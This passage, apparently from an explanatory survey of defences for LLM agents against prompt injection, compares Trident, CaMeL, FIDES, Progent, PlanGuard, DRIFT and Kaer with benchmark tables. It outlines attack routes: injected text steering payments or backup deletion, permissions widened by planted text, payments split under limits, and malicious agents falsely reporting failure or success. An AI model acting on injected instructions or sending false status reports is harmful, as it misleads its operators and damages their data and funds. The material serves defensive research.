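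The paper's example is an agent told to deal with a caterer's email and pay the invoice. The email may influence which of three known suppliers the agent pays, but the account number has to come from the company's own records. No trusted record contains the amount, so the rule lets it come from the email but limits it to $5,000. For the storage agent, a rule of the same form could allow it to delete a backup only if the catalogue lists a second copy and a restore test of that copy succeeded. The root policy can also count payments, which stops an agent from getting round a limit by making many small ones.

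The root policy resembles a set of commitments exempt from the override. If an action breaks the root policy, the software refuses it without asking anyone. If an action complies with it but goes beyond the rules for the task, the software asks the user, who sees the exact action with any untrusted text marked. The planner learns only whether the action went ahead.

*Trident* compares these defences on ReplanInject, its own benchmark of 45 tasks, nearly all of which leave part of the plan to untrusted text. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5. One column of attack rates is for a user who approves every request, and the other is for a user who rejects every request that shows the attacker's action.

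| Defence | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeed, user approves all | Attacks that succeed, careful user | What the design guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 12.9% | No requests | Nothing |
| CaMeL | 8.8% | 0.0% | No requests | No tool call from outside the program |
| FIDES without approvals | 3.3% | 0.0% | No requests | Calls obey a policy on the sources of data |
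| FIDES with approvals | 75.2% | 6.0% | 0.0% | Nothing for calls the user approves |
| Progent | 55.7% | 7.0% | 5.8% | Calls obey permissions that planted text can widen |
| *Trident* | 64.4% | 3.4% | 0.0% | Every call obeys the root policy |

FIDES with approvals completed the most tasks with this model, but it asked the user about 1.5 times per run, compared with 1.2 for *Trident*. With at most one approval, FIDES completed 54.7 per cent of tasks and *Trident* 57.3 per cent. *Trident* costs $0.10 to $0.24 per run, compared with at most $0.05 for an undefended agent. *Trident*'s developers wrote the root policies by hand, which could have favoured their system, but with GPT-4.1 it completed 52.5 per cent of tasks using generic policies and 54.2 per cent using the original ones.

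The careful user in the table is an ideal. Anthropic's paid testers, asked to review commands in a coding session, let through about 86 per cent of the dangerous ones. If the storage agent's operator did as badly, most attacks that reached her would succeed. Permissions would still help, because they limit the harm she can approve. Across all four models in the test, approving everything let through at most 4.8 per cent of the standard attacks.

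### Checking each action against the original task

A checker can also test whether an action belongs to the task. In *PlanGuard* (2026), a separate planner receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and lists the actions the task should need. The system then checks each action the working agent proposes against that list. Small differences, such as two spellings of the same date, are common, so a second stage can examine the agent's reasoning before the system decides. This makes the system less rigid, but planted text may have shaped that reasoning. Claude Code's classifier avoids this risk by ignoring the agent's explanations.

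DRIFT similarly draws up an expected sequence of tool calls and a checklist for their contents, and a language model decides whether to allow departures from them. On the 60 replanning tasks with GPT-4o, DRIFT reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 37.8 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Without attacks, the agent completed 30 per cent of the tasks, down from 53 per cent. This is a better compromise between security and task completion than CaMeL's on these tasks, but DRIFT lacks CaMeL's guarantee because the model that decides on departures can be wrong.

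These checks test whether an action is relevant to the task, as *OSGuard*'s label for unrelated actions does, so they are more likely to stop the storage agent from copying its credentials than from deleting the backups. An adversary who knows about the task check will suggest harmful actions that look like part of the job.

### Replanning without taking anyone's word for it

None of these checks directly addresses false reports that something is impossible. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for this problem. Its central planner assigns steps to other agents, any of which might be malicious, and must change the plan when a step fails. In most such systems, the failing agent explains the failure in its own words, and the explanation can contain instructions.

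In Kaer, the failing agent must choose a reason from a fixed list. The planner sees only that reason and the repairs allowed for it. Software then checks that the new plan satisfies the same policies as the old one. If an agent that compresses files for the storage agent fails, it can report that it lacks a tool or some information, but it can't add that the operator would prefer to delete the backups. The planner might give the job to another agent, with C1 still in force. The report ends one attempt without changing the commitment, which Rao and Georgeff's single-minded rule doesn't ensure.

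Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer on tasks that require replanning, using two recent OpenAI models.

| System | Attacks blocked | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 92.3% and 88.0% | 64.3% and 65.7% |
| ControlValve, which restricts changes to a preset policy | 69.8% and 80.4% | 54.3% and 34.3% |
| Magentic-One, which has no defence | 35.0% and 47.8% | Not compared here |

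The design guarantees that every revised plan obeys the policies, but a malicious agent can still cause delay by reporting failures that never happened.

It can also falsely report success. Most of the attacks that got past Kaer used results that nobody had verified, and when its developers added a language model to check each agent's output, the share of attacks blocked rose from about 87 to 96.8 per cent. For the storage agent, this kind of false report is the hardest to screen. C1 requires a new backup every night. If a compromised program falsely reports that last night's backup ran, the agent has no reason to act, so it proposes no subgoal for a filter to drop. The agent can find out only by restoring a file from the backup and comparing it with the original.
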